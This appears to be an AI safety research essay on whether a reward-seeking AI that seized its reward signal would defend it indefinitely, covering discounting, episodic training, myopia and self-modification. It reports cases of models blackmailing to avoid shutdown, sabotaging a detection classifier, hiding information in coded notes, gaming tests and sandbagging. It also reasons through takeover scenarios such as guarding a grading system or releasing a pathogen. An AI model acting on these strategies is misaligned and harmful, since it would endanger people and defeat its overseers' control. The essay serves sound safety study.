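The proof must address a difficulty that also affects the AI whose score people can revise. BoMAI's rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which remains after the operator leaves. The agent might consider tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is what the operator types, and that its reward is what the computer stores. An agent that favoured the second hypothesis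 would have a reason to influence the outside world. The magic box in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's later paper involves the same ambiguity.

Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent prefer hypotheses that need little memory. Each of its models of the world can use up to ℓ memory cells to predict what happens during an episode, and the model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Predicting a reward that depends on events outside the room should take extra memory, because the model has to track those events before the episode ends. If the reward depends only on the room, the model can leave the outside world frozen until then.

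They call a model "benign" if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. They assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers, that any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one, and that, as with all results in computer science, nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

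"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" offers a small piece of evidence, described as a proof of concept, for its assumption about memory. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory. The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over its actions in some episodes to teach it, and does so less and less often. So BoMAI's lack of ambition doesn't come from a lack of ability.

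The theorem gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, also makes only informal claims about this period. BoMAI also could not be built, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside a vast number of alternatives.

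Our 24-hour AI does not work in a sealed room, so its actions can affect the outside world while it still has reward to collect. A short horizon then protects people only if it is too short for a takeover to increase the AI's total reward. Cohen concedes that a sufficiently myopic agent would leave its reward alone, but that doesn't settle how short the horizon must be, and a fairly short one can still be too long. Suppose honest work earns an agent 0.9 at each step, while control of its reward would earn it 1. If taking control is sure to work and means giving up one step's reward, the agent gains by doing it when more than ten steps remain. An AI that collects a reward every minute for 18 hours has 1,080 steps left, so it could earn nothing for almost 108 minutes while it took control and still come out ahead.

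### Whether episodic reward removes self-preservation

A more sweeping claim appears in recent work by Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, who argues that a safe superintelligence must place no value on its own continuation as such. Formally, take two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the agent is running in one and not in the other. Let U be the agent's utility and G the degree to which it achieves its goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for all such pairs,

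U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Mao proposes giving reward episode by episode, with nothing accumulating across episodes, as one way to build an AI that prefers to keep running only to the extent that this helps achieve its goal. Mao argues that such an AI has no reason to try to ensure it exists in later episodes, because it receives no reward for doing so, and that this removes the main way reinforcement learning produces self-preservation.

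For a reward-seeker, Mao's definition gives much less protection than its name suggests. It excludes agents that value survival for its own sake, but the arguments for permanent defence don't assume such an agent. If G is the total reward the agent receives from now on, a wireheaded agent that defends its signal forever satisfies the equation, because it values running only for the reward that running brings. Any protection has to come from limiting G to reward within the episode.

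The argument about episodes holds for an AI that values only its present episode, but only once that episode is over. Until then, the AI still has a reason to survive. Mao cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4, facing imminent shutdown in a simulated workplace, resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. That kind of resistance is useful within a single task, so rewarding each episode separately would not obviously prevent it. The argument also assumes that an AI trained on separate episodes will learn to value them separately, which depends on training.

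Mao's second measure is to reward an AI for making itself easy to replace, so that shutdown becomes its best option whenever a better successor exists. This might work on a reward-seeker whose reward people still control, but a wireheaded AI already gets the maximum reward without stepping aside.

Mao acknowledges some of these limits. The formal result covers only the self-interested motive for deception, and Mao relies on the two measures about reward to deal with deception that serves a goal. A capable system might also work out that its own survival is useful. Mao proposes barring the system's own existence from its planning, but a system could bring it back under another description, such as "task continuity". Mao calls this an open problem. The paper's experiments don't settle the matter, because they only score the language of 600 AI-generated texts for attitudes such as concern for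 one's own future. No experiment varies how reward is divided into episodes and then measures whether the AI resists shutdown.

### What the AI leaves behind

Suppose everything favours the AI becoming passive. It seeks one score and receives it at hour 24, nobody can revise the score, and no other instance takes over the defence. People can now switch the AI off, but what they can recover depends on what it did in the preceding 18 hours.

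The AI gave no weight to anything after hour 24. If cutting the power to a city reduced the chance that someone would interrupt the grading program, the resulting harm wouldn't count against the plan. Cohen and colleagues raise a similar concern even about BoMAI, which might try to extract a high reward by threatening the operator with damage in the outside world. It would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care about the outside world. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because an operator who does nothing once outside can prevent BoMAI's actions from having any effect there, so it could hardly make a credible threat. An AI connected to the internet could affect the outside world without going through an operator.

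An AI that wants reward for a single day is in one respect more reckless than one that wants it forever. The second AI will need electricity, spare parts and a working computer next year, so it has some reason to keep power stations and factories running, though not necessarily to protect the people in them. The one-day AI can use up or destroy anything, as long as its reward lasts until the day ends.

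An episodic reward-seeker also has less time and less to gain. Carlsmith points out that an AI told to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm can probably get more than 99% of the available value without doing anything destructive, unlike one that wants as many as possible across all time. Similarly, an AI with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing its score before midnight could gain almost nothing from a violent act that might fail. As in the hazard model, the danger is greatest while people are trying to reverse the seizure.

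If the AI released a pathogen to keep people away from the building, the pathogen could keep spreading after the AI lost interest at hour 24. Machines the AI had set to guard the signal might also keep guarding it, since the AI would have had no reason to give them a stopping time.

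## Which horizon training produces

No setting in the training code fixes how far ahead an AI cares about reward. Developers choose a discount factor and an episode length, and the training algorithm adjusts the AI's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The AI's own horizon is a side effect of those adjustments and of what the AI had learned earlier.

### What a training discount can teach

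In basic reinforcement learning, as Redwood Research describes it, training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, so the discount factor γ determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards. The agent in the earlier example can have 5 now or wait two steps for 10. If developers train it with γ = 0.9, waiting has a return of 8.1, so training strengthens waiting. But any agent whose own discount factor is above about 0.71 would also wait. After thousands of such choices, the developers could rule out an agent whose own discount factor is 0.5, but not one whose factor is 0.75 or 1.

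To tell whether an agent has γ = 0.99 or γ = 1, developers would need choices on which the two disagree, such as a reward of 1 now against 1.5 fifty steps later. The later reward is worth 0.91 to an agent with γ = 0.99, which takes the 1, while an agent with γ = 1 waits. If developers trained with γ = 0.99 and included many choices like this, waiting would earn a lower return, and training would weaken the tendency to wait. If they included none, the training rewards would not favor either agent.

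The same reasoning applies to rewards after the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues assume that training maximises reward until the end of time when they argue that the best policy would prevent people from ever stopping its tampering. Carlsmith argues that training can't directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode, because later events can't affect the updates to the model. In his example, developers train a model on month-long episodes. This pressures the model to care about the month but not about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and training would penalise it for giving up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies. A model could avoid this penalty by hiding such concerns until training is over.

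The two claims conflict less than they seem to. A policy that maximised an endless sum of rewards would guard its reward indefinitely, but that objective is theoretical, and actual training adds up a finite number of rewards. An AI can score perfectly on that finite sum and still care about reward for all time, provided it never sacrifices reward in the present episode to get more in a later one. Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't rule out a far-sighted reward-seeker, but it does mean that Bengio and colleagues need a further reason to expect an AI to care about reward beyond what it was trained on.

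### One reward at the end

When a language model gets its single reward at the end of an episode, every action has the same return only if the discount factor γ is 1. With γ = 0.99 per step, the first of 1,000 steps would be credited with about 0.004% of the final reward, and training would barely affect how the model starts a long task.

A model that gets only one reward per episode never has to choose between a reward now and a reward later in the same episode, so its training doesn't teach it how to weigh a stream of rewards. Once it had seized its reward signal, it might be able to reward itself every second, which never happened in training. Its training rewards are consistent with either valuing every reward equally and continuing for as long as it could, or wanting one high score and then stopping.

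Common algorithms could also teach an AI to care about reward only up to some amount. Redwood Research notes that they often cap how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually at around 20%, so returns above a certain level bring no extra reinforcement. Suppose an AI's concern for its total reward levels off in this way, and it has already collected 99% of the value it could ever get. It would still prefer to keep its signal, but the last 1% might matter less to it than a slight wish to leave people alone. Such an AI could become quiescent even though it never stopped caring about reward.

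### Longer episodes

Developers are training models on longer tasks. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that reinforcement learning ran over periods of a week at most. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward and not develop ambitious long-term goals.

Carlsmith's point about direct pressure holds equally for five-minute and year-long episodes, but he still suspects that longer episodes make a goal without an end date more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks will be more accustomed to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. If it did form a goal that extended past the episode, it would already have most of the habits needed to pursue it. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model that cares about a whole year is more likely to come to care about the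 indefinite future than one that cares about five minutes. He can't justify this intuition. One possible justification is that training favours simple goals, but he doubts that "five minutes" is any simpler than "a month".

Very long episodes are impractical. If developers wanted an AI to maximise a company's profit over the next year, they would have to wait a year for each reward. Carlsmith discusses rewarding the AI straight away instead, according to whether its behaviour seems likely to lead to the profit. The AI might then learn to aim at the developers' assessments, which would make it a reward-seeker with a short horizon. Or it might learn to want the profit itself, and then the length of the episode would not limit how far ahead it looked.

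He worries about the AI that learns to want the profit, because the developers' judgement is less exact than the real outcome would be. They may see that the AI is steering the company towards success in three years without seeing whether it will also do a lot of harm on the way, so they could instil a long-term goal they didn't intend. This AI matters less for the question of wireheading, though, because an AI that wants profit has little reason to seize its reward signal. A wireheaded AI that guards its signal indefinitely must both want reward and have a long horizon, and this kind of training seems likely to produce only one of the two.

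### Algorithms that look past the episode

An algorithm can favour behaviour that pays off later even when its designers have set it to ignore later reward. Agents in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) did this when they gave 10 to the next day's agent instead of taking 1 for themselves. In that paper, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike investigated which algorithms behave this way. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the learner's performance, "revealed" if the learner would come to behave that way given enough training, and "hidden" if it is present but not revealed.

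Those agents were in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves, and an agent trained with γ = 0 should always defect. Q-learning sometimes failed to produce this behavior, and so did population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

Copying the best learners would undo the short horizon. Suppose that each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward or give 10 to its successor, and that the algorithm compares agents every ten days. An agent that always gives will collect 90 from its own earlier gifts, while one that always takes will collect 10, so the algorithm copies the giver. Copying therefore favors agents that earn more over ten days, even though each update optimizes reward over at most one day.

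The researchers found the same effect in a task with no rewards. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes all the error on the other number at the next. Ordinary training settled on guesses of zero, while population-based training often learned to guess above 0.5.

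Krueger and his co-authors also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that none of them stays long enough to benefit from what it set up. This worked in both tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced learners that changed their users' interests earlier, faster and more.

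These were small learners with no concept of reward, so the experiments are not evidence about what an advanced AI would want. But they show that setting the discount factor to zero in the code does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. The learners' behaviour reached about as far ahead as the comparison did, which gives no reason to expect an unlimited horizon.

Developers of language models also compare versions and keep the ones they like. An AI that takes control of its reward whenever it gets the chance will tend to get caught, and its developers will then train it further or replace it. Redwood Research thinks that repeated selection of this kind could favour what it calls influence-seekers, AIs that want their own way of behaving to survive and will give up reward for this. An influence-seeker offered free control of its reward in an honest test would decline in order to hide what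 it wants. Its horizon would typically extend as far as the selection does, perhaps through its deployment but not for decades. It would have little interest in guarding a number in a register but a strong interest in preventing anyone from replacing it, which it could do permanently if it had enough power.

### Why an AI might want reward for more than its own episode

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, published in March 2026 by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and a co-author, starts with what a language model learns before reinforcement learning. The text it has read usually refers to an AI by a single name, however many copies are running. Developers may then train it to have a consistent character. In its published constitution for its Claude models, for example, Anthropic aims to give them a stable identity across instances. If a model comes to see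 itself as one AI across many copies and then learns to pursue reward, it may pursue reward for every copy that shares its weights, or even for every model with its name.

Whether training corrects an AI's concern for reward beyond its own episode depends on whether episodes affect each other. Suppose developers reward a model for a task and then, in a separate episode, for honestly describing how it did the task. If the model cheated, a confession might lead the developers to close the loophole, and later instances would then get less reward. An AI that cares about those instances might not confess, and it would then score worse for honesty. Something similar could happen when several instances work on one codebase and each is rewarded for its own part. An AI that cares about all of them will neglect its own part to help with another. Tampering with an evaluator to benefit the next episode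 also takes effort and risks a penalty in the current one.

If episodes never interact, none of these penalties arise, and an AI that wants reward across episodes can get through training without hiding anything. Mallen and the co-author think this describes much of current training, but expect this to change as developers train more models together. Training pressure against such an AI could also be weak when interactions are rare. If one episode in a thousand offered a chance to give up half the reward to benefit another instance, an AI that always took it would earn only 0.05% less on average than an AI that never did.

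Even a strong penalty might not change what the AI wants. Training would weaken the tendency to hide cheating in confessions, but the AI might learn only to be honest in confessions and still want reward for its other instances everywhere else. The post lists as an open question whether training changes the goal or the way of pursuing it when an AI fails because of both.

An AI could also protect its wider goal on purpose by acting during training as though it cared only about the current episode, accepting the loss to its other instances, and waiting until its developers could no longer modify it. It would have to know what its training was rewarding, plan around that, and carry out the plan without mistakes.

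### The odds of each kind

There are several reasons to expect training to favour the on-episode reward-seeker. Thinking about other episodes uses computation without raising the score. An AI with wider concerns may wrongly conclude that it is outside training and stop hiding them, or it may pass up an obvious cheat for fear of being noticed. Training might also remove the wider concerns before the AI learns to hide them.

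There are further reasons why training might remove a beyond-episode horizon from an AI that wants reward. On-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers differ only in whose reward they want, so a small change in the model's idea of itself could turn one into the other. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also gets repeated chances during training to help other instances get reward, so it is more likely to act on that goal and have it trained away. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would know that it couldn't get far in training, so it would have no reason to take risks there. The beyond-episode reward-seeker might also care only about the near future, in which case it would not protect its goal against changes that took effect later.

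On the other side, a beyond-episode reward-seeker that conceals its aims would do well on the developers' tests because it wants to be deployed, whereas an on-episode reward-seeker doesn't care about deployment. Both must already understand how graders work, and much of that knowledge would help the beyond-episode reward-seeker conceal its aims. If concern for reward beyond the episode develops early, it also has the advantage of forming before the narrower concern.

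For near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively estimates that 55% are on-episode, 25% are beyond-episode and conceal their aims, and 20% are beyond-episode and do not. The estimate is based mainly on the expectation that near-future models will be bad at concealment, that their sense of self will be easy to change, and that training episodes will interact to some extent. The post also mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about the end of a conversation, as though it identified with that single instance.

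These numbers are judgements. The combined 45% for the two beyond-episode kinds is not the chance of permanent defence, because "beyond-episode" covers both which instances an AI cares about and how far ahead it cares. An AI that wanted high reward for every copy running this week, and cared about nothing afterwards, would count as a beyond-episode reward-seeker but would stop defending its signal when the week ended. Conversely, an AI in the remaining 55% might defend its signal for a very long time, for instance if it could keep its episode from ending.

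### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Researchers call an AI that ignores later consequences "myopic". LessWrong's *Myopia* describes the extreme case as an agent that considers only its immediate reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) separates myopic training, in which the algorithm rewards only the present result, from myopic cognition, in which the AI gives no weight to the future. Myopic training may lead to myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. The post adds that nobody has yet worked out exactly what myopic cognition is.

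Its main example is a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode will press it every time, so it will receive −9 in every episode after the first. This self-defeating behaviour is reassuring, because an agent that doesn't press the button is giving up reward now for more reward later. An AI that behaves well in training in order to misbehave afterwards would be making the same kind of trade.

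An agent might also hold back without caring about the future. The agent in the previous episode was the same program with the same choice, so the present agent may reason that they almost certainly chose alike. The present agent gets −9 if both press and 0 if neither does, so by this reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, holding back is worth 9 to it *in the present episode*. An agent that reasons only about what its action will cause would press, on the grounds that the earlier choice is already fixed. A commenter on the post argued that policy gradients favour agents that press, while selection between whole policies, as in population-based training, might favour agents that collude across episodes.

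Uncertainty about the current step can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that can't tell which step it is on may be one of those agents. If it thinks the chance of that is more than 10%, the expected loss outweighs the gain of 1 and it leaves the button alone.

Both arguments bear on how a wireheaded AI would treat its successors. Suppose each instance in a series wants reward for only one day, and can strengthen the defences around a shared grading system in its last hour. None of them gains anything by doing so. But an instance might reason that it inherited a secure system because earlier instances thought as it does, and that its own decision in the last hour is the decision all of them make. It would then strengthen the defences for its successors, and the series would guard the system for as long as new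 instances started, even though no instance cared what happened after its own day. An instance that wasn't sure whether its score was final yet would also have a reason to keep the defences up.

A truly myopic AI can still be dangerous, or can fail the button test for uninteresting reasons. The post points out that an agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing buttons. So developers who knew for certain that an AI was myopic would also need to know what its short-term goals were.

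### Training that ignores later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to get useful work out of myopic training. Their method, the one that adds an overseer's approval to each action, sets γ to 0 and maximises

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without looking at how things turned out. All the planning ahead that training rewards therefore has to make sense to the overseer.

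They prove that an agent optimised this way has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not anything at later steps. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control all the states and rewards to the end of the episode. Taken at face value, the result implies that a wireheaded agent optimised this way would have no reason to protect its future reward signal. It would still have a strong reason to deceive its overseer now, and the researchers say their method doesn't address cheating that takes a single step.

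One of their experiments comes close to wireheading. In a simple grid world, an agent scores by moving a block, and a camera monitors the scoring. The intended behaviour is to score once. The agent can instead block the camera and then score twice. To see how the training discount matters, suppose that scoring honestly takes five steps, and that an agent that deals with the camera first scores at steps 10 and 15. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Tampering then has the higher return if

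γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ > γ⁵,

which holds whenever γ is above about 0.908. Training with γ = 0.99 would favour tampering, and training with γ = 0.9 would favour honest work. With γ = 0, a reward five steps away is worth nothing, so the agent would have no reason to go near the block at all. The overseer's approval has to supply that reason.

The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but it scored low on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with the new method scored worse on its own tests and much better on the good ones. In the other experiment, the model judged loan applications and had to keep the applicant's nationality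 out of its notes. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality there in coded form. Across all three settings, ordinary training produced this kind of multi-step cheating and the new method did not. When approval depended on outcomes, the cheating could return even though the optimisation was still myopic.

None of this measures what the agents wanted. The method removes one reason that training gives an agent to plan ahead, but it doesn't necessarily remove the agent's concern for the future. Farquhar and colleagues observe that language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, so myopic training can produce behaviour that works over longer stretches. If developers have also given a model a character of its own, it might pursue distant aims that the training never encouraged. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems,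 because those systems can still do only limited harm. The method may also reduce performance, because an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to understand. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train with longer horizons.

### Looking for a horizon in language models

Mallen and the co-author's most direct evidence that a model might care about reward beyond its own episode comes from a late 2025 experiment. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to cheat for reward, and they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect this kind of cheating. In its reasoning, the model worked out how to make the classifier subtly worse. Nobody was going to use the classifier in that episode, so weakening it could not raise the model's present reward. The model might have been protecting the reward of later instances, but since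 it was trained to cheat, it might equally have learned to act like a cheater without wanting anything for its successors. Mallen and the co-author call this evidence weak.

Much other evidence about reward-seeking would look the same whatever the AI's horizon. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 is asked for a random odd number. A stray note beside the request mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. This suggests that the model cares about the grader, but an AI would have answered 4 whether it wanted reward for five seconds or forever.

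The same research group came closer to testing for a horizon, but the attempt shows how hard this is to test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes how the group trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on invented documents which said that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. A model that cared only about its present score would do its best, while one that cared about its future might underperform on purpose. Kimi did sometimes underperform, which would have looked like evidence of a long horizon from the score alone. But its reasoning showed that it sometimes believed the developers had already erased its abilities, and it was playing the part of a less capable model.

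A language-model version of the button could use the contrastive method that Højmark and colleagues developed. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents in which a certain style of answer earns reward now but lowers the reward of later instances, and another copy on documents in which the style earns the same reward with no later effect. If the first copy avoided the style and the second didn't, the model would be giving up reward for something after its episode. Researchers could then vary the delay before the loss, from a day to a year, to estimate how quickly that concern declined. They would still need to check that the model believed the documents and didn't think it had already suffered the loss.

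## Whether a short horizon would stay short after a takeover

Even if training produced an AI with a short horizon, that horizon might not stay short after a takeover. An AI that controls its reward signal can probably also edit its own code, weights and notes, and people may no longer be able to correct it. It might lengthen its horizon on purpose, or the horizon might lengthen unintentionally as instances of the AI think, leave notes for one another and copy themselves.

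### Why a geometric discounter keeps its discount factor

An agent that discounts geometrically has no reason to make itself more patient. Suppose a wireheaded agent with γ = 0.9 per day faces a 0.0001 chance each day of permanently losing its reward, and could rewrite itself to have γ = 0.99. The rewritten agent would accept a 0.5% risk of losing everything to remove the hazard, because at γ = 0.99 this raises the value of its position from 99.02 to 99.5 days of reward. At γ = 0.9, the same gamble lowers the value from 9.99 to 9.95, a loss of about an hour's reward, so the original agent won't make the change.

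Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent can rewrite its goal or its policy (the rule that picks each action) at any step. A "realistic" agent predicts how its rewritten self would act and judges the results by the goal it has now. It only makes changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its original goal. The model holds the discount factor γ fixed, but giving an agent a higher γ amounts to giving it a different policy, so the theorem also rules out that change wherever the new policy would be worse by the agent's original goal and γ.

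Two other kinds of agent in the paper are less stable. An "ignorant" agent overlooks that rewriting itself changes what it will do later, so it is indifferent to such changes and could alter its horizon by accident. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by whatever goal it will have by then, so it does best by replacing its goal with one that returns the maximum in every situation. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent that could also edit its discount factor γ would raise it, because a higher γ makes the discounted total larger.

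Everitt and colleagues write that in the worst case, the hedonistic agent afterwards cares only about surviving to enjoy its false reward, and that in milder cases it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They don't work out when each would happen. The outcome would plausibly depend on whether the new goal also counts the time after shutdown as perfect.

Trained language models may not plan like any of these three agents. Researchers could test this by letting a model with an apparently short horizon edit its successor's training instructions in an isolated environment. If it often specified a longer horizon, the theorem about realistic agents would predict its behaviour poorly.

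Even a realistic agent protects its horizon only against changes that would happen soon enough for it to care about. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.9, all the reward from day 100 onwards is worth about as much as 23 seconds of today's reward. The agent would give up almost nothing now to prevent a change in its goals that took effect on day 100. It will care more as the day approaches, but by then a slow change may be hard to reverse.

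### Agents that disagree with their later selves

Agents that discount hyperbolically or plan over a moving window are time inconsistent, meaning their plans can change even when everything goes as expected. This gives them a reason to interfere with their later selves.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 immediately and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

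For a wireheaded agent, the 30 might be the benefit of switching the signal off on Tuesday to repair it, and the 16 might be the reward from leaving it on. The agent would plan the repair on Monday but skip it on Tuesday. On Monday it would give up as much as 2 units of reward to make sure the repair happened.

It could do this by rewriting its weights as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, as on Monday, and the agent makes the repair.

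After the rewrite, the weights depend only on the date of the reward, as they do under a power discount, because t + m is the number of days from the rewrite to the reward. The agent's horizon therefore grows with age. Before the rewrite, a reward 100 days away always counted for about 1% as much as an immediate one. Such a reward counts for 50% a hundred days after the rewrite and 91% after 1,000 days. An agent that rewrote itself only to keep its plans would also have made itself steadily more patient, which favours permanent defence.

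By contrast, if an agent with a moving 30-day window permanently kept its first day's weights, the window would always end on day 30, and the agent would stop defending its reward after that.

On day 1, the window agent would gain slightly from rewriting itself to fix its end date. Suppose that on day 25 it will have one chance to remove a hazard of 0.0001 by taking a 0.1% risk of losing everything. If it keeps its window, it will take the gamble, because by then it will care about rewards up to day 54. By its day-1 weights, however, only six days of reward are still at stake on day 25, and the gamble would reduce expected reward by about six and a half minutes' worth. Because this loss is so small, the agent would fix its end date only if the rewrite itself were nearly free of risk. If it did, it would eventually become quiescent.

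An agent that can't rewrite its weights can still predict what its later selves will do and plan around them, which Lattimore and Hutter model as a game with one player per time step. Suppose the agent in the Monday example could also take 9 immediately. It would rather have the 30, which is worth 10 on Monday, but it knows it will end up with the 16, which is worth 8, so it takes the 9. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under some conditions, there is always at least one plan that no later self has an incentive to abandon. There may be several, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

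The agent can also bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might deliberately reduce its later self's intelligence or access to information, so that the later self sees that it does best by trusting the old plan. They add that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face too many situations to plan for. If a wireheaded agent did this to strengthen its defence, its later self could follow a routine but would handle new threats badly, which would give people a better chance of regaining control.

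Miller and Yampolskiy also list reasons an agent might not change its weights. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or the agent may want to hide from people that it can make them. It may dislike the change or have more urgent things to do. Rewritten weights also need a reliable measure of elapsed time, and under relativity a copy that travelled at high speed would return having aged less than the original. A takeover removes the reasons that depend on people. An agent that never changed its weights under supervision might therefore rewrite them soon after a takeover, so its earlier behaviour would be poor evidence about its later horizon.

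How much this matters depends on whether training produces time-inconsistent AIs. Miller and Yampolskiy think an AI whose goals emerge unpredictably will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But they are counting mathematical possibilities, which may differ from what training tends to produce. An AI that kept abandoning good plans halfway through a task would earn less reward, so training should remove some inconsistency within an episode, though it has little effect on how the AI weighs longer delays. Researchers could offer a model choices like the one between 16 and 30, ask for its preference both in advance and at the time, and then let it give up some reward to commit itself early. If its preferences reversed and it gave up reward to commit, that would be evidence that it would bind or rewrite its later self.

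### Faint long-term motives and reflection

The agents discussed so far each have a single rule for weighting the future, but Redwood Research expects real AIs to have mixed motives. It argues that when a mostly short-sighted AI reflects on what it wants, its long-term motives are somewhat likely to win out. A long-term goal gives an AI reason to make sure it still has that goal next year, while a goal such as getting the most reward now gives it little reason to do so.

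Even a very weak long-term motive can greatly increase the risk an AI would accept to protect its reward. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI mostly discounts reward at γ = 0.9 but also has a second concern for reward, a thousandth as strong, discounted at γ = 0.9999. The second concern would almost never change a choice between reward today and reward tomorrow. But maximum reward forever is worth 10 under the first concern and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 under the second. To remove a hazard of 0.0001, an AI with only the first concern would accept a risk of 0.09%, while an AI with both would accept about 25%.

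This AI is also time inconsistent, since a mixture of two discount factors is not geometric. If it rewrote itself to keep the weights it now gives to reward on each future date, the short-term part would shrink by a tenth each day while the long-term part hardly changed. After 66 days the long-term part would be the larger of the two even for immediate reward, and after a year it would make up almost all of the total. This change is an improvement by the AI's original weights, so in this example the long-term motive prevails without any argument persuading the AI.

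Redwood Research also doubts that concepts such as reward apply well to the situations a powerful AI would face. It isn't clear how a reward-seeker would interpret its goal if it had full control of the reward process or could use the resources of other stars. It might decide that the boundaries between episodes are arbitrary and start to want reward for all its instances, or it might decide that one perfect score was all it had ever wanted.

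Redwood Research concedes that an AI's long-term motives may not be the ones that give it the most reason to shape what it will want later. An AI that objects to becoming misaligned with its developers already has a reason to guard against a change in its motives, whatever its horizon. Reflection also requires running the model, and an on-episode reward-seeker whose score is final has no reason to start another instance to think about its values. The reflection argument is therefore weakest for an AI that gets its reward quickly and stops, and much stronger for one that must keep instances running for months because people could still revise its score.

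Researchers could test the argument by letting copies of an apparently short-sighted model work for different lengths of time, some with long periods for open-ended thought, and then offering each copy a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If copies that thought longer were more patient, that would support the argument, and no difference would count against it. Reading the models' written reasoning would not be enough, because a model can act on its beliefs about what a grader wants without stating them, as OpenAI points out in its work on measuring reward-seeking.

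### What is left once reward is secure

A long-term motive could also come to have more effect on an AI's behaviour without any reflection, if the AI can do little more to satisfy its short-term motive. Redwood Research gives the example of an influence-seeker that has passed its developers' checks and is in use without further training. It can't gain much more influence soon, so a small regard for longer-term influence starts to matter more, and it might try to take control of the datacentre or the company to keep its position.

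A wireheaded AI is an even more extreme case, since its reward is already at the maximum. At γ = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.0001, perfect safety would be worth only about 13 minutes of reward to it. Any other motive that outweighed those 13 minutes would determine what it does.

*Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that if even one of an AI's many preferences can't be satisfied, the AI as a whole can't be either. It gives the example of people, who are easily satisfied with enough oxygen but keep wanting to improve the world.

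This doesn't tell us what the unlimited want would be, or whether the AI would have one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs what they want when doing so is cheap. Its central example is an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because it is so keen to score well. Giving it the score might free it to do the work properly. The proposal is for AIs that can't yet plausibly disempower their developers, and Redwood Research would not use it where it risked making an AI more ambitiously misaligned. The first condition no longer holds after a takeover. But satisfying one motive would still leave the others to guide the AI, and if the strongest of those were concern for people, it might hand back control.

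Satisfying an AI's short-term motive can only expose a longer-term one that is already there. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that imitates a person and gives no weight to later steps. It would never give the person a simple plan now just to make them easier to imitate later. If such an agent's reward were secure, it would have no long-term concern to act on and would become quiescent. Developers could look for hidden concerns with a variant of the honest test, in which they guarantee a model its full score at the start of a task and watch what it does with the remaining time. Attempts to gain resources or avoid replacement would be evidence that the model would defend its reward permanently, while stopping or simply doing the task well would be evidence against it.

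### Notes and shared memory

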